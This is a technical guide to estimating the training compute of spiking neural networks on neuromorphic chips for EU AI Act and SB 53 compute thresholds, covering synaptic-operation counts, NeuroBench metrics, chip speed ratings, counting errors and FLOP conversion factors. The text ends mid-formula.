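If a training run uses G = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on conventional hardware and S = 10²³ synaptic operations on a spiking chip, it reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when each synaptic operation counts as k = (10²⁵ − G) / S = 40 FLOP. Valuing a single addition at 40 FLOP would be hard to defend, so the model stays below the threshold under any reasonable factor. If S is 5 × 10²⁴, k falls to 0.8, and the developer has to notify the Commission if a synaptic operation counts as one FLOP but not if it counts as half a FLOP.

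Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption. A provider with a small on-chip share should therefore still estimate it, though a rough estimate may be enough.

### Learning on the chip

When the chip itself changes the weights, it has to calculate each weight change as well as perform the synaptic operations of the forward pass. The amount of computation this adds depends heavily on the learning rule.

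Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is one of the oldest rules. It strengthens a connection that delivers a spike shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it if the spike arrives shortly after. Chips usually implement the rule with traces, running records of recent activity that rise with each spike and then decay. Each neuron needs only one or two traces, and a weight changes only when a spike occurs at one end of its connection.

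In the first layer of the small network, with 20 inputs and 50 neurons firing as before, the forward pass takes 20,000 synaptic operations per time step. STDP adds one weight change for every connection from a firing input (20,000) and one for every connection into a firing neuron (5,000). Learning therefore slightly more than doubles the work, which still shrinks when there are fewer spikes. However, STDP does not directly reduce an error. Developers use it mostly for small networks and simple pattern recognition, so a model near a compute threshold is unlikely to rely on it alone.

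Eligibility-trace methods come closer to ordinary training. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues introduced a prominent one, e-prop, in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (2020). Backpropagation through time has to store the whole sequence and work backward through it, which is awkward for a chip that runs only forward. In e-prop, the chip updates an eligibility trace for each connection as the network runs, recording how much that connection has recently influenced its neuron. The weight change is then approximately proportional to

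Σ_t L_j(t) · e_ij(t)

where e_ij is the trace for the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and L_j is a learning signal that tells neuron j how far the network's output was from the target. This is an approximation, because it ignores some of the ways in which one neuron's spikes affect the error later through other neurons.

In a direct implementation, each connection needs one multiplication to combine the activity at its two ends, a multiplication and an addition to update the stored trace, and a multiplication and an addition to apply the learning signal and add the result to a running total. That is five operations per connection at every time step, whether or not a spike arrived. In the example layer with 100,000 connections, learning takes 500,000 operations per step, which is 25 times the forward pass. With a tenth of the spikes, the forward pass falls to 2,000 synaptic operations,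 but learning still takes 500,000, which is 250 times as many.

| Learning method | Work that learning adds | Operations per time step in the example layer | With a tenth of the spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDP on the chip | One addition per connection for each spike at either end | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| E-prop with a stored trace for every connection | Five operations per connection at every step | 500,000 | 500,000 |
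| Surrogate-gradient backpropagation on a GPU | Four FLOP per connection at every step | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The forward savings from sparse spikes can thus disappear during training, though chip designers can recover some of them. If a trace only decays for ten steps, the chip can multiply it once by the combined decay when it is next needed. If the learning signal arrives only at the end of an input, the chip can apply it once instead of at every step. Simpler versions of the rule build each connection's trace from values stored at the two neurons and skip connections whose neurons are far from firing. Two chips running "e-prop" can therefore differ greatly in operation count, so the developer needs the count for its own implementation.

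Trace updates count toward the training total under the test that Erben and colleagues propose. Updating a trace does not change a weight by itself, but the trace depends on the model's current state and is used to calculate the weight change. A developer that logged only forward synaptic operations in the e-prop example would leave out about 96% of the arithmetic.

Backpropagation can also run on a spiking chip. In *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (2024), Renner, Sheldon and colleagues ran it on Intel's first Loihi chip without a conventional computer calculating the updates. A chain of timed pulses switches on groups of neurons in turn, so the forward signals, error signals and weight changes do not interfere with one another. The network had 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. It correctly classified about 96% of handwritten digits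 and about 79% of images in a harder set showing clothing.

The experiment shows that on-chip backpropagation is possible, but only at a tiny scale. The network has 164,000 weights, so a conventional count is about 984,000 FLOP per training image. Training on 60,000 images for 100 passes would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP, less than a trillionth of the EU threshold. That count leaves out the neurons that provide the timing, whose spikes also trigger synaptic operations. A developer who scaled up this design would need a count measured on the chip, because the conventional formula covers only part of the chip's computation.

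### Chips that keep learning after release

A developer can add up the compute of a conventional training run when it ends. A chip with on-chip learning, however, may keep changing its weights for as long as someone uses it. Every new input is then also training data, and the forward operations that process it contribute to the next weight change, so there is no natural point at which to stop counting.

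Article 51(2) sets no time limit on the compute that counts. The phrase "prior to deployment" in recital 111 seems to exclude compute spent after release, but the recital says the total "includes" compute used before deployment, which leaves room for other compute. The European Commission treats any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after the model is on the market, and expects providers to monitor compute throughout that lifecycle. A provider could argue in court that the recital stops the count at release, but it would be unwise to plan on winning, especially if the provider retrains the model centrally and sends out updates.

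California's SB 53 leaves less room for this argument. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It is unclear whether small, continuous weight changes on a chip count as a "material modification".

Learning on a customer's own device is harder to classify. The weights change in response to the customer's data, and the customer may control them. The Commission considers such control an important factor in deciding who modified a model. But the provider built the learning rule into the product, and the customer may not know that any training is happening. If the customer counts as the modifier, only its own compute counts toward the one-third criterion. If the customer cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk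 model, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Individual devices are unlikely to reach either figure. A device that performs a billion synaptic operations per second while learning reaches about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Each copy has its own total as long as the changes stay on each device. If the provider merges the changes into one model, their compute is added together, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce merged weights. A million such devices would then add about 3 × 10²² operations in a year to the compute of the original model, which is counted once.

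Large machines run by the provider could matter sooner, though not at today's scale. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and lets it continue learning on the Loihi 2 system at Sandia, at the unrealistically high rate of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. If each operation counts as one FLOP, the model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 120 years. On a thousand of these machines, it would take about 45 days. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. If it planned the continued learning before release, the notice would be due well before day 45.

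### A procedure for the compliance officer

1. List every machine that trained the model or produced inputs for its training, including the machines that trained any weights it reuses. Record who ran each one.

2. Remove the work that the Commission excludes, such as evaluations and failed experiments. Keep forward passes whose results fed into a weight change, even if a different machine made the change.

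3. Add up the floating-point work. If it accounts for all the training, no conversion is needed, and the ordinary estimate is the answer. This will be the result for most spiking models, including SpikingBrain.

4. For training work on a spiking chip, obtain separate counts for the forward pass, the traces and the weight changes. Calculate the value of k at which the model would reach the threshold. If k is far above any factor the developer could defend, record the calculation and stop.

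5. If k is within a plausible range, choose a conversion factor, document the reasons and calculate the total with and without the converted operations.

6. If the model will keep learning after release, estimate how many operations it will add each month and when it could cross the threshold. Repeat the estimate whenever the learning rule, the number of devices or the way their changes are merged is altered.

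The officer should keep the records from each step. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

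## Counting events on a digital spiking chip

A developer who knows which neurons fired on a digital spiking chip, and how many connections leave each of them, can count the chip's synaptic operations exactly. This count leaves out the work of updating neurons and, if the chip learns, updating weights.

### The formula

The number of synaptic operations (SynOps) is the number of spikes multiplied by fan-out, summed over all time steps, layers and neurons:

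SynOps = Σ_t Σ_l Σ_i s_il(t) · f_il

Here s_il(t) is 1 if neuron i in layer l fires at time step t, and 0 otherwise. The fan-out, f_il, is the neuron's number of outgoing connections. The inputs count as a layer because their spikes also pass through connections.

In a fully connected network, the fan-out is the number of neurons in the next layer. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the next layer, so the fan-out is much smaller. It is smaller still at the edges of the image. In a recurrent network, neurons also send spikes back to their own layer, and those connections count toward the fan-out too.

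If the chip updates every neuron at every time step, the number of neuron updates is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of time steps. The number of learning updates depends on the learning rule and can far exceed the number of SynOps, as it does for e-prop. The developer should report SynOps, neuron updates and learning updates on separate lines because each involves different arithmetic.

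### A worked layer

Suppose 1,000 inputs are fully connected to 1,000 neurons, which makes 10⁶ connections. The network runs for 20 time steps, and 5% of the inputs fire at each step. Each step then has 50 spikes, each of which triggers 1,000 additions, for a total of 50,000 SynOps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input spikes | 50 per step × 20 steps | 1,000 |
| SynOps | 1,000 spikes × 1,000 connections each | 10⁶ |
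| Dense count | 10⁶ connections × 20 steps | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Neuron updates | 1,000 neurons × 20 steps | 2 × 10⁴ |

The dense count, which covers every connection at every step, is 20 times the number of SynOps because only one input in 20 fires.

Dividing the SynOps by the number of connections gives a useful check. If r is the average share of inputs that fire at each step and T is the number of steps, then

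SynOps per connection = r × T

In the worked layer this is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the spiking layer performs as many additions as a conventional layer of the same size performs MACs. Over 100 steps at the same firing rate, it would perform five times as many. A network that rarely spikes can therefore need more operations than a conventional one if it runs for enough steps.

Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, use the same count in a study of what limits the speed of these chips. For two fully connected layers of N neurons each, they put the SynOps per time step at

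m · w · N²

where m is the share of sending neurons that are active and w is the share of connections whose weight is not zero. With m = 0.05, w = 1 and N = 1,000, the formula gives the same 50,000. If the developer prunes the layer by setting 90% of its weights to zero, w falls to 0.1 and the SynOps fall to 5,000 per step.

Pruning hardly reduces the number of neurons that must update their potential, because the chance that a neuron receives no spike in a given step is (1 − w)^(mN) = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

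Zero weights reduce the number of SynOps a chip executes only if the chip can skip them. Yik and colleagues found that current chips have a limited ability to do this in convolutional networks. If a chip fetches a zero weight and adds it anyway, the developer should count the addition, because a GPU's multiplications by zero count too. The developer should therefore find out how many additions the chip executes, which can be anywhere between the effective count and the dense count.

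The word "event" in a chip log can also refer to spikes, messages or SynOps. If the developer spreads the 1,000 receiving neurons over four cores, the chip sends a copy of each spike to each core. The 1,000 spikes then become 4,000 messages, but the layer still performs 10⁶ SynOps.

### What NeuroBench measures

The closest thing to a common counting standard is NeuroBench, a set of tests and open-source software for brain-inspired computing. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025, Nature Communications) describes it. The paper has a hundred authors from universities, public laboratories and companies, including Harvard, Delft University of Technology, Sandia National Laboratories, Intel and the Swiss chip maker SynSense.

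NeuroBench has two tracks. The algorithm track evaluates a network independently of the hardware, so researchers can take part even if they only simulate their network on a GPU. Its four tasks are learning new spoken keywords from a few examples, detecting objects in video from event cameras, predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain signals, and forecasting a chaotic series of numbers. The software measures each network's task performance, memory use, sparsity and number of synaptic operations.

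The system track measures the accuracy, time and energy use of a network running on an actual chip. Its tasks are recognising places from their background noise and solving an optimisation problem. On the first task, SynSense's Xylo chip and an Arduino microcontroller both reached about 80% accuracy, but Xylo used about 33 times less energy per recording, excluding idle consumption. The system track doesn't count operations, so only the algorithm track is directly useful for a compute threshold.

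NeuroBench divides synaptic operations into three figures:

- **Dense** operations include every connection, even if the weight or the input is zero.
- **Effective MACs** include only connections with a non-zero weight and a non-zero input, in layers whose inputs can take any value.
- **Effective ACs** (accumulates) are the same for layers whose inputs are only −1, 0 or 1.

*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023, preprint) explains how the software makes the effective count. It replaces every non-zero weight and every non-zero input with 1, runs the layer and adds up the outputs. In the worked layer, 50 inputs are 1 at each step, so each of the 1,000 neurons outputs 50 and the outputs add up to 50,000. For the dense count, the software sets all weights and inputs to 1.

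This method accounts for operations that are easy to miss when looking only at spikes. Many networks normalise, or rescale, a layer's outputs before applying the next set of weights. Rescaling can turn zeros into other numbers, in which case the next layer needs a MAC for almost every connection, no matter how few neurons fired. In the conventional object detector that NeuroBench uses as a baseline, effective operations are 87% of the dense count even though 63% of the activations are zero, mostly because of normalisation.

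The original metrics leave out biases, neuron updates, and the work of preparing the data and interpreting the output. They are defined for digital hardware that runs in time steps, so they do not cover analog chips. The software counts operations only while a trained network processes test data, so it does not count training.

Later versions of NeuroBench's source code fill one of these gaps by assigning 4 basic operations to each update of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and between 6 and 24 to more elaborate neuron models. The 4 operations match the earlier equation for the leaky neuron: one multiplication for the leak, one addition for the input, one subtraction for the reset and one comparison with the firing threshold. At this rate, the 2 × 10⁴ neuron updates in the example layer take 8 × 10⁴ operations, or 8% of the layer's SynOps count.

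The software also reports dense and effective figures for neurons. The effective figure leaves out neurons whose potential did not change. For a chip that updates every neuron at every step, the developer should use the dense figure.

### Spiking and conventional networks on the same task

NeuroBench's baseline results show that a spiking network can use either more or fewer operations than a conventional one. The table gives effective operations for three tasks, the first two from the 2025 paper and the third from the sample results published with NeuroBench 2.3.0.

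| Task | Network | Score | Effective operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, before learning new ones | Conventional | 97.1% correct | 7.85 × 10⁶ MACs per recording |
| | Spiking | 93.5% correct | 7.30 × 10⁷ ACs per recording |
| Finger movement (first monkey) | Conventional | R² of 0.593 | 3,836 MACs per prediction |
| | Spiking | R² of 0.593 | 276 ACs per prediction |
| Speech commands | Conventional | 86.5% correct | 1.73 × 10⁶ MACs per recording |
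| | Spiking | 85.6% correct | 3.29 × 10⁶ ACs per recording |

In the keyword task, the spiking network needs about nine times as many operations per recording as the conventional one. The paper lists only 3.65 × 10⁵ accumulates for the spiking network, which is fewer than the conventional network's count, but that figure covers a single execution that processes 5 milliseconds of sound. The spiking network runs 200 times for each one-second recording, while the conventional network runs once. The spiking network performs about 21 SynOps per connection for each recording.

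The speech-command results appear instead to be totals for the whole recording. The spiking network's memory footprint suggests that it has about 145,000 weights, so its dense count of 29 million operations covers about 200 time steps. Multiplying that figure by 200 would count the time steps twice. Anyone using a NeuroBench result has to check how many time steps it covers.

The speech-command network also shows why an average firing rate is a poor basis for a count. About 3.3% of its neurons are active on average. Multiplying this by the dense count gives roughly 960,000 SynOps, but the measured number is 3.4 times higher. This is probably in part because the average leaves out input spikes, which also trigger additions. Spikes from neurons with more outgoing connections trigger more additions, so the developer has to weight each neuron's firing rate by its fan-out.

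The finger-movement task is the clearest success for spiking networks. The two networks predict equally well, and the spiking one needs about a fourteenth as many synaptic operations. But updating its 52 neurons, at 4 operations each, adds about 200 operations to the 276 synaptic ones. Neuron updates are a large share of the total here because each neuron receives only about five spikes per step, compared with 50 in the worked layer.

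Some networks described as spiking perform most of their operations in conventional layers. NeuroBench's hybrid object detector performs 3.76 × 10¹⁰ MACs per run and only 5.6 × 10⁸ accumulates. The spiking part accounts for about 1.5% of the operations, so the conversion factor chosen for spikes would hardly change the total.

### Synaptic operations per second

A developer without a log of spikes may want to start from the chip's rated speed, as the Commission's hardware-based formula does. Makers often rate spiking chips in synaptic operations per second, but they do not appear to share a definition, so two makers using that unit may be measuring different work. Kashif and colleagues also point out that makers have reported results for Loihi, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker in different units, including synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, which made systematic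 comparison impossible.

IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. The number of synaptic operations (SynOps) it performs per second depends on how active the network is. If every neuron fired 20 times a second and had 128 connections in use, the chip would perform about 2.6 billion SynOps per second. At 200 spikes a second and 256 connections, it would perform about 51 billion. A SynOps rating for such a chip is therefore of little use without the firing rate and number of connections it assumes.

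Synaptic operations on Intel's chips changed between generations. The first Loihi sent binary spikes, so each operation was an addition. Loihi 2 can also send graded spikes, which carry an integer. In their study of bottlenecks, Yik and colleagues describe a synaptic operation on Loihi 2, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck as fetching a weight, multiplying it by the input and adding the result to a running sum. This is a MAC if the spike is graded, but only an addition if it is binary. Two programs on the same chip can therefore run at the same number of SynOps per second while one does twice as much arithmetic as the other.

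SpiNNaker has no dedicated circuit for synaptic operations. Its processor cores simulate neurons and synapses in software, so each synaptic operation takes several instructions to fetch the weight, add it and store the result. The developer should count only the addition, because FLOP counts for GPUs also leave out the instructions that move data.

Newer machines have much higher ratings, but the same questions apply. DeepSouth, a machine announced by Western Sydney University in Australia, emulates spiking networks at 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, according to Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain*. Its developers say this equals the rate of the human brain. Comparing this rating with another machine's requires knowing whether it is a peak or a measured rate, and whether each operation is an addition or a MAC.

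### One machine with two speeds

Hala Point, the Loihi 2 system at Sandia used as an example in earlier sections, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power consumption of 2,600 watts (Intel, 2024). It also contains over 2,300 conventional x86 processors for supporting work. If those processors do any floating-point arithmetic during training, the developer has to count it separately.

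Intel gives very different speeds for the same machine. When it runs conventional neural networks, it supports up to 20 petaops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Intel also gives rates of more than 380 trillion "8-bit synapses" and more than 240 trillion "neuron operations" per second. The 20-petaop figure is about 53 times the synapse rate.

The larger figure probably includes operations that the machine skips. Intel measured its quoted efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt on a network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active at a time. Such a network needs only 1% of the operations that a dense one would. If the 20 petaops come from a similar test and include the skipped operations, the machine actually performs about 200 trillion operations per second, which is within its rated 380 trillion. This is an inference from the numbers, since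 Intel does not say whether it counted this way.

The estimate depends heavily on which of the two speeds is used. The table assumes that the machine runs continuously at the stated speed and that each operation counts as one FLOP, although the right factor for a synaptic operation is a separate question.

| Speed used | Time to reach 10²³ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 petaops | 58 days | 16 years |
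| 380 trillion synapses per second | 8 years | 830 years |

Intel's synapse rate is about three times the 1.3 × 10¹⁴ SynOps per second assumed earlier for this machine. The machine could not practically reach 10²⁵ FLOP at either speed in the table, but at the higher speed it could reach the indicative threshold for general-purpose models in two months.

For a spiking network, the developer should use the 380 trillion figure, multiplied by the share of that speed the network achieved. The 20 petaops figure would count additions the machine never made. If the developer has logs of the spikes, a direct count is better than either figure.

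It would also be wrong to add Hala Point's 380 trillion SynOps per second to its 240 trillion neuron updates per second. The worked layer has 50 SynOps per neuron update, so running it at the full synapse rate would take only 7.6 trillion neuron updates per second, about 3% of the rated neuron speed.

### Counting errors

Probably the easiest mistake is to use a chip's peak speed as its actual speed, since the peak speed is on the maker's website and the actual speed has to be measured. On many spiking chips, all the cores wait for the slowest one before the next time step begins. In the earlier network with 100 inputs, 1,000 middle neurons and 10 outputs, suppose one core holds the middle layer and an identical core holds the output layer. At each step, the first core performs 20,000 SynOps and the second performs 500. Even if the first core works at full speed, the second is almost always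 idle, so together they reach only about half their rated speed.

How a network is arranged on the chip can change the running time without changing the number of SynOps. Yik and colleagues made networks on Loihi 2 run up to 1.83 times faster by dividing and placing them better. An estimate based only on hours and peak speed would have fallen by the same factor, although the chip did the same arithmetic. They also found that neuron updates or message traffic limit the speed of some networks, which leaves the synaptic circuits idle for part of each step.

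Leaving out neuron updates matters most when spikes are rare. If q is the number of operations per neuron update and n is the average number of spikes that reach each neuron per step, neuron updates add q/n operations for every SynOp. With q = 4, they add 8% to the total when n = 50 and double it when n = 4.

Published firing rates usually come from a test set and may be wrong for training, because the number of spikes changes as the weights change. Developers also often train a network to spike less, which makes it faster and saves energy. Yik and colleagues do this as the first step in speeding up a network. The finished network is then likely to spike much less than it did at the start. If the layer in the worked example averaged a 10% firing rate over all of training but only 5% in the final test, a developer using the test rate would report half the true number of SynOps. The best solution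 is to log spikes during training, or at least to measure each layer's firing rate at regular intervals.

Each of these errors leaves a sign that an outside reviewer can look for, as do the other mistakes described above.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Peak speed taken for actual speed | The total equals the rated speed multiplied by the hours. Dividing it by the dense count gives a firing rate much higher than the logs show, or even above 100% |
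| Neuron updates left out | The count for a blank input is zero, although the chip updates its neurons at every step |
| Firing rates taken from a test set | The report gives one firing rate for the whole of training |
| Count for one time step taken for the whole input | Doubling the number of time steps does not change the reported total |
| Average firing rate used without fan-out | The total differs from the sum of separate counts for each layer |
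| Messages between cores counted as SynOps | The total rises when the developer spreads the same layer over more cores |
| Skipped operations included | The total stays the same when the number of spikes falls |

The first check can be done by hand. Suppose a developer trains the worked layer on a billion examples and reports 10¹⁶ SynOps for the forward pass, calculated by multiplying the system's rated speed of 10¹⁴ SynOps per second by its 100-second run time. The dense count for a billion examples is 2 × 10¹⁶, so the report implies that half the inputs fired at every step. If the logs show that only 5% fired, the true count is 10¹⁵ SynOps, and the system ran at a tenth of its rated speed.

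## Choosing how many FLOP a synaptic operation is worth

A developer converts synaptic operations (SynOps) into FLOP by multiplying their count by k, the number of FLOP that one SynOp is worth. Published work supports values of k from about 0.2 to 100. Most of the disagreement is about whether k should measure the arithmetic or energy that the chip uses for one SynOp, or the conventional computation that would do the same job.

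The table applies the main candidate values to the example layer from the previous section, which has 10⁶ connections and performs 10⁶ SynOps and 2 × 10⁴ neuron updates over 20 time steps.

| What the factor prices | Candidate | Calculation | Result for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation | One operation per SynOp | 10⁶ × 1 | 10⁶ |
| | The same, plus neuron updates | 10⁶ + (2 × 10⁴ × 3) | 1.06 × 10⁶ |
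| | One MAC per SynOp | 10⁶ × 2 | 2 × 10⁶ |
| | Bit width, 8 bits against 32 | 10⁶ × 8/32 | 0.25 × 10⁶ |
| | Energy of an accumulate against a MAC | 10⁶ × 0.9/4.6 | About 0.2 × 10⁶ |
| The result | Matching conventional layer | 10⁶ connections × 2 | 2 × 10⁶ |
| | Dense simulation on a GPU | 10⁶ connections × 20 steps × 2 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| | Brain-derived factor of 1 to 100 | 10⁶ × 1 to 100 | 10⁶ to 10⁸ |

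The highest result is about 500 times the lowest, so the choice can decide whether a model is above a threshold. In an earlier example, a model that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on GPUs and 5 × 10²⁴ SynOps on a spiking chip reached the EU threshold at k = 0.8. Counting each SynOp as one FLOP puts that model above the threshold, while the bit-width and energy factors leave it below.

These factors apply to the SynOps of the forward pass. If the chip also learns, its trace updates and weight changes are ordinary additions and multiplications, which the developer can add to the total without conversion.

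### One addition as one operation

A binary spike triggers one addition at each connection, so the usual convention for counting FLOP gives k = 1. With neuron updates included, the formula is

FLOP = SynOps + q × (neuron updates)

where q is the number of operations in one update. NeuroBench's figure of four for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron includes adding the input to the potential. The SynOp count already covers that addition, because a neuron that receives 50 spikes performs 50 additions directly onto its potential. That leaves three operations for each update, so the 2 × 10⁴ updates in the worked layer add 6 × 10⁴ operations, or 6%.

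Other researchers choose different values of q. *Spiking Neural Network for Intra-cortical Brain Signal Decoding* (2025) counts two MACs, or four operations, per neuron per step. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) models a neuron without a leak, which needs one comparison per step and a subtraction only when it fires. With these choices, the total for the worked layer ranges from about 1.02 × 10⁶ to 1.08 × 10⁶, a difference that would rarely matter.

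The main advantage of k = 1 is that it counts the arithmetic the chip performed. An outsider can check the count from the spike logs, and the developer doesn't have to assume what another machine would have done. But k = 1 is too low for graded spikes, which also need a multiplication.

The converted FLOP count can also be a poor guide to what the network achieved. *Low Latency Conversion of Artificial Neural Network Models* (2022) compares two spiking versions of the same image classifier. One ran for 8 time steps and used 476,035 spikes per image, and the other ran for 300 and used 17,965,810. With k = 1, the longer run would count as roughly 38 times as much computation, but its accuracy was 4.54% lower.

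### One MAC per synaptic operation

Setting k = 2 treats every SynOp as a multiplication and an addition. This is the correct count for graded spikes. For binary spikes, the best argument for k = 2 is consistency with conventional networks, because the usual convention counts two operations even when a GPU multiplies a weight by 1 and adds the result.

Low-precision conventional networks strengthen the argument. *STEP* (2025), which describes a platform for testing spiking transformers, notes that some hardware can split a low-precision MAC into a series of accumulates and skip the zero bits. Across 12 conventional image networks, Yan and colleagues measured an average of only 1.08 to 1.29 active bits per non-zero input, so each MAC took little more than one shifted addition. The developer of such a network would still report two operations per MAC, so a developer who reports one operation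 per SynOp reports about half as much for nearly the same circuit activity.

The counterargument is that a FLOP count describes the mathematics, whatever shortcuts the circuit takes. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) takes this approach and counts a MAC as two operations even where the hardware merges them, but it also notes that spiking hardware performs no multiplication. Setting k = 2 would then count a million multiplications in the worked layer that never took place, so for binary spikes it works better as a cautious upper value than as the main estimate.

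### Scaling by bit width

A bit-width factor values a SynOp in proportion to the bit width of its numbers. If the weights have 8 bits and the reference FLOP has 32, then k = 8/32, and the worked layer comes to 0.25 × 10⁶ FLOP. The rationale is that an 8-bit adder is much smaller than a 32-bit one, and some export-control formulas also weight operations by bit width.

Both numbers in the fraction are open to dispute. Most large models now train mainly in 16-bit formats, and against a 16-bit FLOP the factor doubles to 0.5. The weight's width may also be the wrong numerator, because the potential needs more bits than a single weight. In the worked layer, 50 signed 8-bit weights can add up to 6,350, which takes 14 bits to store. A 14-bit adder would have a factor of 14/32, or about 0.44.

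The larger problem with weighting synaptic operations by bit width is unequal treatment. Under the European Commission's equal-precision rule, a developer who trains on GPUs in an 8-bit format must count every operation in full. A developer who applied the weighting to a spiking chip would report a quarter as many operations for the same number of additions. If regulators wanted to weight operations by bit width, they would have to do so for GPUs too, and every existing training estimate would change.

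### The energy ratio

The most common conversion factor in research on spiking networks is the energy of an accumulate divided by that of a MAC. The figures are usually the 0.9 and 4.6 picojoules given earlier, which Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on the older 45 nm manufacturing process. *Enabling Spike-based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) concludes that one conventional operation equals about five spiking ones, and *TS-SNN* (2025) uses the same ratio.

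For the worked layer, the ratio gives 10⁶ × 0.9/4.6, or about 0.2 × 10⁶ MACs. A MAC is two FLOP, so this is about 0.4 × 10⁶ FLOP. A developer would get 0.2 × 10⁶ FLOP only by counting a MAC as one FLOP.

This ratio compares energy use, whereas FLOP count arithmetic. Developers do not report fewer FLOP when a new generation of GPUs does the same multiplications with less energy. With an energy-based factor for spiking chips, a developer could move a network to a more efficient chip, end up with identical weights and report less compute.

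*Hybrid SNN-ANN* (2021) cites 2.8 to 360 picojoules per SynOp across neuromorphic chips. Dividing by 4.6 picojoules per MAC gives 0.6 to 78 MACs per SynOp, so this conversion would credit the least efficient chip with the most computation for the same additions. The paper does not multiply its efficiency results by five, on the grounds that the comparison would be unfair.

The ratio also depends on the number format and on what else the comparison includes, as the table shows for the worked example's 10⁶-SynOp layer.

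| Comparison | Accumulate | MAC | Layer expressed in MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 45 nm | 0.9 pJ | 4.6 pJ | 0.20 × 10⁶ |
| 32-bit integer accumulate against the same MAC | 0.1 pJ | 4.6 pJ | 0.022 × 10⁶ |
| 8-bit integer addition against the same MAC | 0.03 pJ | 4.6 pJ | 0.0065 × 10⁶ |
| Floating-point arithmetic plus memory access | 16 units | 25 units | 0.64 × 10⁶ |

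The second row uses the comparison in *Brain-Inspired Online Adaptation for Remote Sensing with Spiking Neural Network* (2024), and the 8-bit figure in the third comes from *To Spike or Not To Spike*. Both rows compare an integer operation with a more energy-intensive floating-point one, so much of the apparent saving comes from the change of format, which a conventional network could also make.

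The last row uses the energy model in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026), which counts a 32-bit addition as one unit of energy, a multiplication as four and a memory access as five. A MAC uses 25 units, for one multiplication, one addition and four memory accesses. An accumulate uses 16, for one addition and three memory accesses. Counting memory access raises the energy ratio of an accumulate to a MAC from about one fifth to nearly two thirds.

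Energy figures from newer manufacturing processes do not give a better constant. Yan and colleagues estimate that an accumulate takes 0.054 picojoules on a 22 nm process, about a seventeenth of the older figure. Part of that drop comes from the number format, because their circuits add integers. Dividing the new accumulate energy by the old MAC energy would give a factor of about 0.01, which would mostly reflect the difference between two generations of chips. Their MAC energy also rises with the number of bits in the input, so the ratio of accumulate to MAC energy varies from network to network even within one process.

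The five-to-one ratio is a weak guide even to energy, because arithmetic is often a small part of a chip's energy use. *STEP* finds that a spiking transformer uses slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision conventional one, but more in total, because the chip has to read and write the neurons' potentials at every time step. When Yan and colleagues raised or lowered the energy of an accumulate and of a MAC by 50%, the spike rate at which a spiking network uses as much energy as a conventional one moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. The same change in the energy of moving data between cores shifted that rate from 5.7% to as low as 3.4% or as high as 10.8%.

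Some papers state energy in FLOP, which can mislead a developer looking for a conversion factor. *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2016) expresses the energy of synaptic events and neuron updates in units of the energy that one FLOP requires on standard hardware. Its efficiency of 0.76 for one image network measures energy use, not the number of operations, and means that the spiking version would use more energy than the conventional one.

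### The matching conventional layer

The factors so far convert the operations the chip performs into FLOP. A developer can instead count the FLOP a conventional network would need to produce the same output. For a fully connected layer that processes one input, this is 2 FLOP per connection, or 2 × 10⁶ FLOP for the layer in the worked example.

The comparison depends on how the spikes carry information. According to Bouvier and colleagues, most artificial spiking networks use rate coding, in which a neuron represents a number by how often it fires. Over 20 time steps a neuron can fire between 0 and 20 times, so it can represent 21 levels, or about 4.4 bits. A conventional layer with 5-bit inputs can do the same job in one pass, using one MAC for each of its 10⁶ connections.

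Yan and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a simple spiking neuron. Each outgoing spike subtracts the firing threshold θ from the potential, which leaves a remainder smaller than θ at the end of the run. The number of outgoing spikes is therefore

n = ⌊ Σ_i w_i · k_i / θ ⌋

where k_i is the number of spikes from input i, w_i is the weight on its connection, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the weighted inputs add up to 7.3 and θ is 1, the neuron fires seven times. A conventional neuron can calculate the same number in one step. The proof assumes that the neuron has no leak and that its total input at each step is at least zero and less than θ. When these conditions fail, a rate-coded neuron conveys at most as much as its conventional match, and possibly less.

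The matching layer does not give a fixed price per SynOp. Dividing its 2 FLOP per connection by the number of SynOps per connection gives

k = 2 / (r × T)

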